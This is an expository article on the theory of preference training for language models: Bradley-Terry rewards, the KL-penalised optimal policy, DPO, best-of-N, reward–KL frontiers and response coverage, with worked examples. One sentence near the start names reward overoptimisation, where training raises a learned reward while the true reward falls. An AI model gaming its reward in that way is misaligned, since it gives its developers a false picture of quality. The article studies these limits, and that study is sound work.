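# How far human preference feedback can change a language model, and what theory can guarantee

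## How does preference feedback change a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and adjust the model to give more responses like the ones people pick. The method suits tasks that most people can judge but nobody can write a scoring rule for, such as answering tactfully.

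The technique grew out of work on video games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to language models with most of the parts that developers still use. People chose the best of four sampled responses, the researchers fitted a score to those choices, and a penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. ChatGPT made the method famous in 2022.

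Preference training is now one of several stages in training a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025, latest version November 2026), distinguishes it from instruction fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers, for example to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the computing power that goes into leading models. Preference training covers what a program cannot easily check, which Lambert describes as largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

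Mathematically, a language model is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this rule a policy and write it as π, where π(y) is the probability of response y. Preference training starts from one policy, the reference model π_ref, and produces another. We can use theory to work out how far the new policy can be from π_ref, and in which directions.

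### From human choices to a learned reward

Lambert illustrates style with two responses to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One is blunt advice to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other opens with sympathy and then gives gentle advice. Suppose a model could give only these two responses, the blunt one with probability 0.8 and the warm one with probability 0.2. Real models spread their probability over vastly more texts, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

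The developer samples both responses from the reference model and shows them to a person, who picks the warm one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI project that made this a standard method. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to get the reference model. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs. In the last stage, a reward fitted to the rankings scored the model's responses to 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. In comparisons with the largest model trained only on example answers, labelers preferred the final model's answers about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

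To turn choices into a score, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the true reward, a hidden number for how much people value a response. When two responses have equal rewards, people are equally likely to choose either one. When the rewards differ by 1, people choose the better response 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

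Fitting a reward means running this formula backwards. Say 100 people compare the two responses and 73 choose the warm one. For a candidate gap d, the log-probability of those votes is

73·log σ(d) + 27·log σ(−d)

The slope of this expression is 73 − 100·σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.73, so the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), or about 1. With this maximum-likelihood fit, the learned reward's predicted win rates match the observed ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same point about image generators, which developers can train in the same way. If all 100 people had chosen the warm response, there would be no finite best-fitting gap, because the likelihood would keep rising as d grows.

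In practice, nobody collects a hundred votes on one pair. The learned reward is a neural network, often a copy of the reference model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the recorded pairs. One choice about a nervous speaker therefore also shifts the scores of responses to other prompts. This is how feedback on a few tens of thousands of prompts can influence the model's behaviour on prompts outside that set.

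Preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same reward gap and labelers chose independently, that agreement rate would imply a gap of about 1.6 under the Bradley-Terry model. Each labeler would then pick the better response with probability 0.84, and two labelers would agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. The learned reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6% of the time.

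The formula also uses only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point. The OpenAI team set the zero point so that the contractors' example answers scored zero on average.

### KL divergence

Training against a reward needs some measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

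KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all responses, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose training raises the warm response from 0.2 to 0.5, so that the blunt one falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The divergence is

0.5·log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.8) = 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223 nats

The measure depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them gives 0.193 instead. Preference training penalises the version in the formula above, which puts the new policy first. A policy that always gives the warm response is log 5, or 1.61 nats, from the reference model. This is the maximum for any policy over these two responses that favours the warm one more than the reference model does. But if the reference model never gave the warm response, any policy that sometimes did would be infinitely far from it.

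### The penalised objective and its exact solution

Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses and β is the penalty strength, the price in reward of one nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among responses where the learned reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason matters because of overoptimisation, in which the learned reward goes on rising while the true reward falls.

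This objective has an exact solution, and most of the theory of preference training starts from it. Write the objective as one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Take out a factor of −β, and move the reward inside the logarithm by writing r(y)/β as log exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] )

The bracket in the denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it:

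π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting π* into the previous line gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same. So the best policy is π*, the tilted distribution, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). Any other policy scores below the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

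Give the warm response a reward of 1 and the blunt one a reward of 0. The solution then looks like this:

| Penalty strength β | Probability of the warm response | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

The table is easiest to read in terms of odds. The tilt multiplies the odds of the warm response by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 that factor is about 7.4, which raises the odds from 1:4 to nearly 2:1. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. People in this example prefer the warm response only 73% of the time, yet the lightly penalised policy (β = 0.1) gives it almost always. A trained model therefore does not reproduce the split of opinion in its data, and with a small β it can almost always give the response that only a mild majority prefers.

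Small values of β are common in practice. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, tried values from 0.01 to 0.05. These values mean little without the scale of the reward, since doubling both r and β leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. The 2019 work on language models rescaled its learned reward to a variance of 1 for a similar reason. Even so, the results in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* were quite robust to learned rewards with very different output ranges, which one would not expect from the formula alone.

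The derivation assumes that training can choose any distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the result as an idealised calculation because nobody can list all possible responses and reweight them. Real systems approximate it, most famously with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model samples a response, the learned reward scores it, and PPO adjusts the model's parameters towards responses that scored well. For each token (a word or a piece of one), PPO subtracts β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it adds the learned reward at the last token. The log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the total subtracted equals the KL penalty on average, but this doesn't guarantee that the model ends up near π*.

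### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution also works in reverse. If every reward has its optimal policy, then every policy is optimal for some reward, and taking logarithms of the tilted distribution recovers it:

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

Z is hopeless to compute for real text, because it sums over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z cancels from the difference. What remains is a predicted preference that depends on nothing but the policy and the reference model:

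P(a preferred to b) = σ( β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β·log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model itself to fit this expression to the human choices by maximum likelihood, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning. As a check, the β = 0.5 row of the table gives 0.5·[log(0.65/0.2) − log(0.35/0.8)], which comes to 1, the reward gap that produced that policy.

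Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the implied gap is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. With 73 votes for the warm response and 27 against, training at first raises the warm response's relative probability. Once the implied gap reaches about 1, the 73 votes each have weight 0.27 and the 27 votes against each have weight 0.73, so their effects cancel and the gap stops growing.

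In the ideal case, DPO and the two-stage route have the same optimum, provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. They differ when data are finite. PPO keeps sampling and scoring new responses, while basic DPO learns only from the preference pairs already collected.

### Best-of-N

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's parameters. With N = 4, the nervous speaker gets the warm response unless all four draws are blunt, which happens with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. The warm response therefore appears 59% of the time, compared with 20% for a single draw. Each answer requires four generations, although developers can also train a model to imitate the selected responses.

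The KL divergence of the best-of-N policy from the reference model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Papers long treated this formula as the exact value, until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, which has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the earlier example, with N = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats and the true divergence is 0.36. The gap arises because the same response can be drawn more than once. The paper also shows that the formula is close to correct for long texts, where any exact response is very improbable, as long as N is not too large.

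### Ceilings, guarantees and impossibility results

Theorists have proved a good deal about this process, including two kinds of upper bound with opposite implications. An upper bound on the reward that training can gain limits what training can achieve, while an upper bound on how far training falls short of a good policy guarantees a minimum level of performance.

A KL budget limits how far a model can move from its reference model, whatever data or algorithm a developer uses. In the running example, no method that stays within a budget of 0.47 nats can make the model give the warm response more than 65% of the time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives ceilings on reward for a given reward function and reference model. Because a fixed budget and a fixed penalty are two forms of the same problem, varying the penalty weight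 β gives the best reward available at each budget. Training may not reach these ceilings. In the paper's experiments, PPO and DPO stayed well below the ceiling, while best-of-N came close.

A guarantee that training reaches a good policy needs assumptions about the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove such a guarantee for a modified version of DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. If human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the model class meets certain conditions, then with enough comparisons the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. A far better policy may exist among responses that the comparisons barely cover, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee that training will find it.

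An impossibility result is a proof that no algorithm can succeed on every problem of some type. Such a proof typically compares two worlds. For example, if a third response to the nervous speaker appears in no comparison, and no assumption ties its reward to the rewards of the other two, people could love it in one world and hate it in the other. The preference data are the same in both worlds, so any algorithm treats the response the same way in both and must be wrong in at least one.

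Huang and colleagues prove an impossibility result of this type for human choices that need not follow from any single score. In that setting, data that cover only one good policy are not enough for any algorithm to work. The same paper gives an algorithm that works when the data cover more, so changing the assumptions can remove the impossibility.

There is no proof that the standard methods find the best policy from the data developers really have. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that these methods need preference data spread evenly over all prompts and responses to converge to the optimal policy, and that such data are extremely hard to get. Even without this guarantee, the methods plainly improved on the supervised model in the OpenAI project.

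### Four sources of limits

The tilted distribution, π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, also roughly shows where the limits come from. One source is the penalty, since for a given reward, β alone determines how strongly the odds can shift. Another is the starting model, because the formula multiplies π_ref's probabilities. A response with probability zero stays at zero under any finite reward, and one that the reference model almost never produces may never appear during training, and so may never be rewarded.

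The data set a limit because the reward r is, in practice, always learned from them. Comparisons determine r for responses similar to those people have judged, and its values for other responses are extrapolated. The remaining limit comes from the form of the feedback, and more labels of the same kind do not remove it. A comparison records which of two responses to a prompt someone preferred, but not why, or whether either response was good in absolute terms. The usual method of fitting r then merges the choices of people who may want different things into a single number.

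## How far does the KL penalty let the model move, and what can the move gain?

The KL penalty is the easiest of the four sources of limits to analyse, because the tilted distribution describes its effect exactly. Suppose that training reaches the exact optimum, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest learned rewards among responses to a prompt. Then R and β limit how far training can shift the odds of any behaviour, whatever preference data produced the reward.

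### The ceiling on odds

A behaviour can be any set of responses to a prompt, for example all the responses that contain an apology. Its odds are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Tilting multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β)/Z. The total probability of the behaviour therefore changes by the average of this factor over the responses in the set, and the probability of everything else changes by the average over the remaining responses. Dividing one by the other cancels Z:

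new odds / old odds = (average of exp(r/β) inside the set) / (average of exp(r/β) outside it)

Both averages weight responses by their probability under the reference model. Each lies between exp(r_min/β) and exp(r_max/β), so their ratio lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). The odds rise by the full factor of exp(R/β) only when every response in the set has reward r_max and every other response has reward r_min.

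Take R = 1 and β = 0.1, which makes the factor exp(10), or about 22,000. Give a favoured behaviour a reward of 1 and everything else a reward of 0. The result depends heavily on how common the behaviour was to begin with:

| Starting probability | Probability after training | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 2.30 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 99.6% | 4.56 | 0.986 |
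| 0.1% | 95.7% | 6.43 | 0.956 |
| 0.01% | 68.8% | 5.71 | 0.688 |
| 0.001% | 18.1% | 1.61 | 0.181 |
| one in a million | 2.2% | 0.19 | 0.022 |

A policy that always shows a behaviour with starting probability p is at least log(1/p) nats from the reference model, so its KL penalty is at least β·log(1/p). With β = 0.1, this minimum is 1.38 for a one-in-a-million behaviour, more than the reward of 1, so the optimal policy rarely shows it. For a behaviour that starts at about one in 22,000, the minimum penalty equals the reward, and the optimal policy shows it half the time. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor by which the reward multiplies the behaviour's odds, to about 485 million, and the optimal policy then shows the one-in-a-million behaviour 99.8% of the time.

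The same factor limits how far training can suppress a behaviour. If one unwanted behaviour gets the lowest reward and everything else gets the highest, a behaviour that starts at 1% falls to about one in 2.2 million. A model that answers ten million such prompts would still show it about four or five times. The limit also applies to each prompt separately. On a prompt where the reference model misbehaves 99.99% of the time, the trained model misbehaves 31% of the time. With finite rewards and a positive β, every response that is possible under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability.

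These numbers depend on R, and R = 1 is modest. If the learned reward fits human choices well, R = 1 means that people prefer the best response to the worst only 73% of the time. If they would prefer it 98% of the time, R is about 4, and with β = 0.1 the factor becomes exp(40), more than 10¹⁷. A limit that high hardly constrains the model, and the result then depends on whether training ever samples the rare behaviour. In DPO, β alone does not cap the factor, because unanimous labels push the implied reward gap up without limit.

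The exponential factor is also specific to the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues show that under a KL penalty the probability of a single response can grow or shrink by a factor of up to exp(R/β). Their modified version of DPO adds a chi-squared penalty, so it penalizes the probability ratio π/π_ref itself as well as its logarithm. This limits any increase to a factor of roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the behaviour that started at 1% would rise to about 9% instead of 99.6%.

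### The ceiling on KL divergence

The same assumptions give two upper bounds on the KL divergence. The simpler one is R/β. Training multiplies the probability of any response by at most exp(R/β), so the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one is at most R/β. The KL divergence is an average of these logarithms, so it is also at most R/β.

When the penalty is strong, R²/(8β²) is a tighter upper bound on the KL divergence. We can derive it by applying the tilt gradually, with weights exp(s·r) and s rising from 0 to 1/β. The KL divergence grows at the rate s·Var(r), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the current policy. Because the reward stays within a range of width R, its variance is at most R²/4. Integrating s·R²/4 from s = 0 to s = 1/β gives R²/(8β²).

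Data privacy researchers use the same mathematics. The exponential mechanism, one of their tools, draws an output at random with weights that grow exponentially with a score, as the tilted distribution does. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) states that if the log-ratio of two distributions spans a range ε, then the log-odds of any event differ by at most ε between them, and their divergence is at most ε²/8. Setting ε = R/β gives the ceilings in this section.

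In the nervous speaker example, the warm response had probability 0.2 and a reward advantage of 1. At β = 0.5, the second ceiling is 0.5 nats and the actual divergence is 0.47. Once R/β exceeds 8, the ceiling R/β is the smaller of the two, and it is fairly loose. With R/β = 10, the largest divergence any reward can produce is about 6.7 nats. It occurs when a favoured behaviour starts at about 0.04% and ends at 90%, which is why the KL column in the table rises and then falls.

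### A square-root ceiling on reward

A model can move a long way without gaining much, so the reward needs its own ceiling. The derivation of the tilted distribution already contains one. The maximum of the penalised objective is β·log Z, so every policy satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·log Z

This holds for every positive β, including values that nobody trained with. To get a usable limit from it, we need to know how large log Z can be, and that depends on how often the reference model produces very high rewards. Mathematicians call a reward sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its extremes are no more common than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Precisely, the condition is

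log E_ref[exp(t·(r − E_ref[r]))] ≤ t²σ²/2 for every t

Set t = 1/β and write "gain" for the rise in average reward over the reference model. The two inequalities combine into

gain ≤ β·KL + σ²/(2β)

The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2·KL), where it equals √(2σ²·KL).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved this bound for reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Experimenters had already noticed that reward tends to grow with the square root of the KL divergence. The theorem shows that no algorithm can beat that rate when rewards are sub-Gaussian. If σ = 1, a KL divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2, and a gain of 4 needs at least 8 nats.

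A reward with range R is always sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2. For the nervous speaker at β = 0.5, the bound is 0.49 and the true gain is 0.45. For the behaviour that rose from 1% to 99.6%, the bound is 1.51, which is useless because no policy could gain more than 0.99. Mroueh also considers a bounded reward unrealistic, since reward models usually end in a linear layer, whose output is unbounded. The sub-Gaussian bound requires only a limit on how common extreme scores are. If high scores are somewhat more common than that, a weaker condition called sub-gamma still gives a bound, with an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

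When the learned reward has heavier tails, the bound fails, and a small KL divergence puts no limit on the average reward. Suppose that the reference model produces rewards above M with probability exp(−√M), and that training moves 0.1% of its probability onto responses with a reward of 10,000. These responses had a probability of exp(−100), so the move adds about 0.001 × (100 − 7), or 0.09 nats, to the KL divergence and raises the average reward by 10. Moving 0.01% onto responses with a reward of one million instead adds about 0.1 nats and raises the average reward by 100.

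Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, restore a finite limit by replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, a related measure that gives more weight to large probability ratios. The first move above measures about 86 nats under the order-2 version, compared with 0.09 under KL. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Real responses have a maximum length, so their rewards are finite, and ordinary sampling would never find a response with probability exp(−100). An optimiser that searches directly for high-scoring strings might find one. Zhang and colleagues found that Rényi penalties were also more robust than KL to attacks of that kind.

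### The exact gain

The square-root bound is only an upper limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the exact gain of the optimal policy, and the proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the tilted distribution gives, for every response,

log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z

Average both sides over responses from the trained policy, and the left side becomes KL(π*‖π_ref). Average over responses from the reference model instead, and it becomes −KL(π_ref‖π*). Subtracting the second equation from the first removes log Z:

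gain = β·[KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)]

Statisticians call the sum in brackets the Jeffreys divergence. In the example with a starting probability of 1%, the KL divergences in the two directions are 4.56 and 5.30 nats. Their sum times 0.1 is 0.986, which matches the rise from 0.010 to 0.996.

The penalty is β times the KL divergence in the first direction, here 0.456. Subtracting it from the reward gain leaves the improvement in the penalised objective, which is β times the divergence in the second direction, here 0.530.

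This formula assumes nothing about the tails of the reward except that the averages are finite. It applies only to the exact optimum, π*, but it still gives an upper limit for every method. A policy with a higher average reward than π* at the same or a smaller KL divergence would also score higher on the penalised objective, so π* would not be the optimum. As β varies, these optima trace out a curve called the reward–KL frontier.

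The square-root bound is exact when rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is σ, tilting shifts the distribution up by σ²/β without changing its width. The KL divergence is then σ²/(2β²) in both directions, and the gain equals √(2σ²·KL).

### Predicting the gain before training

The identity has a practical drawback, since computing the two divergences directly seems to require the trained policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the gain as a covariance. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of a response. The trained policy's average reward is the reference model's average of w·r, and the reference model's average of w is 1. So

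gain = E_ref[w·r] − E_ref[w]·E_ref[r] = Cov_ref(r, w)

Everything on the right comes from the reference model. In the 1% example, w is 99.55 for the favoured behaviour and 0.0045 for everything else. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × (99.55 − 0.0045), which is again 0.986.

To estimate the gain for a prompt, a developer draws n responses from the reference model and scores each one with the reward. The estimates are

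gain ≈ A − (1/n)·Σ r_i

KL ≈ A/β − log[(1/n)·Σ exp(r_i/β)]

where A = Σ r_i·exp(r_i/β) / Σ exp(r_i/β) is the average score after reweighting. No training is necessary, and neither are the model's probabilities for its responses. The same samples serve for every value of β, so one batch gives the whole frontier.

The estimates reflect only the responses that were sampled. In the 1% example, 100 draws miss the favoured behaviour 37% of the time, which makes the estimated gain zero. With 1,000 draws, they miss it about once in 23,000 attempts. The problem gets worse as β falls, because a few high-scoring samples then receive most of the weight. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were typically enough, but that 10 or 100 gave frontiers that were too low and ended too early.

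### The KL divergence of best-of-N

To compare best-of-N with this frontier, we need the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model. The usual formula is log N − (N − 1)/N. To derive it, let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that a given response outscores. If no two responses share a reward and each is very improbable, u for a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest u among N draws has density N·u^(N−1), which is also the factor by which best-of-N changes the probability of a response at rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor under best-of-N, which is log N + (N − 1)·E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/N for the largest of N draws.

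This derivation depends only on the order of the rewards, not their sizes. Mroueh shows that the formula is exact when every response has a different reward and the rewards are continuously distributed. Otherwise it is only an upper bound, because ties between rewards, such as those from repeated draws of the same text, make the true value smaller.

The formula can overstate the KL divergence, as it does for the favoured behaviour that the reference model shows 1% of the time. With N = 230, the probability that at least one draw shows the behaviour is 1 − 0.99²³⁰, or 90%. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, the true divergence is 3.83 nats, while the formula gives 4.44. With N = 1,000, the true divergence is 4.60 nats and the formula gives 5.91. Raising N further barely increases the true divergence, because even a policy that always shows the behaviour is only log 100, or 4.61 nats, from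 the reference model.

The error is large when the model has few plausible answers. Beirami and colleagues found the formula already loose at N of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" They propose an estimator that also uses the reference model's probability for the selected response. The estimate stays close to the formula when that probability is far below 1/N and levels off when the probability is far above 1/N. This corrects for drawing the same text repeatedly but not for different texts with the same score, so the estimator would still overstate the KL divergence with a pass-or-fail reward and many possible wordings. Either error makes best-of-N appear to move the model further from the reference than it does.

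Best-of-N also has a limited win rate, which is how often its response scores higher than a fresh one from the reference model, with ties counting half. The comparison uses N + 1 independent draws from the reference model, N for best-of-N and one for the fresh response. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so Beirami and colleagues get a win rate of at most N/(N + 1), or 80% for best-of-4.

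Best-of-N equals the tilted distribution only for some rewards. It multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by N·u^(N−1), whereas the tilt multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that when no two responses tie, the two are equal only if r equals β·(N − 1)·log u plus a constant. In that case, rewards have a maximum, and the amounts by which responses fall short of it follow an exponential distribution. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, many responses tie, and best-of-N with random tie-breaking always matches some tilted distribution. In the example, N = 230 corresponds to β of about 0.15.

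For long responses, the two policies become similar under weaker conditions. Balasundaram and Rameshwar assume that each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text and that the reward is a sum of local terms. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence per token between the two policies goes to zero as responses get longer. But the result requires N to grow exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats of KL divergence per token, a 200-token response already needs an N of about 22,000. Also, many rewards, such as whether an argument is coherent, are not sums of local terms.

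### How close do real methods come?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four methods with the estimated frontier on two tasks. The first was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters. The second was giving safe answers to prompts from BeaverTails, which try to elicit harmful ones, with the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr-7B. The researchers estimated the frontier from 10,000 reference-model samples per prompt and ran best-of-N with N up to 10,000. They also trained models with PPO, with DPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. For each training method they searched over many settings. The largest gains were:

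| Method | BeaverTails, up to 9.14 nats | TL;DR, up to 7.96 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-N reached more than 98% of the limit on both tasks. GRPO reached about three quarters, and DPO about 60%. The PPO result on TL;DR comes from a run so noisy that the researchers left it out of their main comparison. The maxima in the table occur at different KL divergences, but the trained models also fell well short of the frontier at every KL divergence tested.

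The near-perfect match for best-of-N calls for some caution at the largest KL divergences. Reweighting n samples cannot give an estimated KL divergence above log n, which is 9.21 nats for 10,000 samples, and the BeaverTails curve ends at 9.14. Near that limit, the estimated reward depends on one or a few top-scoring samples per prompt. It cannot exceed the highest score among the 10,000 samples, and best-of-10,000 also selects the highest-scoring sample. Some of the agreement therefore follows from how the estimator works, and the true maximum reward could be higher. This matters less at smaller divergences, since estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincided over most of the range.

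A calculation that involves no sampling also suggests that best-of-N is close to optimal. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, best-of-4 gains 1.03 on average, while the ceiling at the same KL divergence is 1.13. Best-of-100 gains 2.51 against a ceiling of 2.69, and best-of-10,000 gains 3.85 against 4.05. Best-of-N therefore achieves 91% to 95% of the maximum gain in these cases.

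It is less clear why the trained models fall short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that training uses fewer samples per prompt than best-of-N, or that the scale of the reward is badly calibrated, but they leave the question open. With β = 0.01 and the same batch size, DPO gained 1.690 on BeaverTails at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ but only 0.516 at 10⁻⁶. At least part of the gap therefore reflects the difficulty of optimising a neural network, which the theory leaves out. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DPO, which is not trained on the reward used to evaluate it.

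Best-of-N's efficiency requires extra computation every time it answers. Getting near the limit at the high end took close to 10,000 generations and as many reward scores for each prompt, which the researchers consider impractical for a deployed product. For now, the frontier is more useful for judging how much a trained model could still improve. Better optimisation could raise the reward of a model far below the frontier without more KL divergence, but a model already close to it needs a larger KL budget, a different reference model or a different reward to score higher.

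### What the frontier leaves out

The frontier is calculated for a given reward, and the calculation is equally valid if that reward is wrong. The gain of 2.7 on BeaverTails, for example, is measured by a learned safety reward. The same paper analyses imperfect rewards separately.

KL divergence is also a crude measure of what training changes. In the first table above, 0.19 nats was enough to make a behaviour about 22,000 times more common, yet researchers often treat a small value as a sign that the model has kept its other abilities. Averaging over prompts can hide still larger changes. If a model moves by 4.56 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the others, the average is below 0.05 nats, but a behaviour could have gone from 1% to 99.6% on the prompts where the model moved.

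The frontier also doesn't measure computation. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with a method that keeps sampling until a response passes a threshold. If only the top 20% of responses pass, this method takes five draws on average, wins 90% of comparisons with the reference model and has a KL divergence of 1.61 nats. Best-of-12 wins up to 92% at a KL divergence of at most 1.57 nats, so it is slightly better by the frontier's standard, but it takes more than twice as many draws.

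All these ceilings are relative to a fixed reference model. Each time a developer replaces the reference model with a partly trained one during training, the ceilings restart from the new model, so the total movement can exceed the ceiling for a single round.

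## Can feedback teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows?

The ceilings in the previous section describe how common a behaviour could become if training reached the exact optimum. Most methods reward responses that the model produces during training, so a behaviour usually has to appear before feedback can strengthen it. A behaviour that occurs in one in a million responses has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 samples.

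### Response coverage and best-of-N

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure how readily a model produces the best responses. For a prompt x, let p(x) be the total probability of all the responses that earn the highest possible reward. On average, the model needs 1/p(x) draws to produce one of them. Response coverage is the average of this number over prompts:

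C = E[1/p(x)]

A smaller C means better coverage. The nervous speaker's warm response has probability 0.2, so C is 5 for that prompt.

Best-of-N fails on a prompt when none of its N draws is among the best responses. If each draw has probability p of being among them, this happens with probability (1 − p)^N, which is less than 1/(pN). The failure rate averaged over prompts is therefore at most C/N, where C is the average of 1/p over prompts. Drawing C/ε responses keeps this rate below ε.

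For a single prompt, C/ε is far more draws than necessary. The formula gives 500 draws for the nervous speaker to reach a failure rate of 1%, but 21 are enough. A number closer to C/ε can be needed when some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose a model always answers 99% of prompts perfectly but needs 10,000 draws on average for each of the other 1%. Then C is about 101. With 10,000 draws per prompt, best-of-N still fails on 37% of the hard prompts, which is 0.37% of all prompts. For a failure rate of 0.37%, C/ε is about 27,000, less than three times the number of draws actually needed.

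This definition suits tasks with a clear set of correct answers. It suits a learned reward less well, because such a reward rarely gives two texts exactly the same score. Usually only one exact text is then the best response, so C can be extremely large even when good responses are common. In such cases it makes more sense to compare the model with a good policy than with a perfect one.

### The coverage profile

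Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this comparison. Let π be a target policy, for example one that answers the way people would like. The coverage profile of the starting model is

Cov_N = probability, for a response y drawn from π, that π(y)/π_ref(y) ≥ N

In words, it is the share of the target's responses that the starting model gives at most 1/N times as often as the target does. Small values are good here too. Suppose the target policy answers the nervous speaker in three ways, and that within each way the two models choose their wording in the same proportions:

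| Kind of response | Target policy | Starting model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle advice | 70% | 35% | 2 |
| A breathing exercise | 25% | 1% | 25 |
| An opening line for the speech | 5% | 0.001% | 5,000 |

Then Cov_10 is 30%, Cov_100 is 5% and Cov_10,000 is zero.

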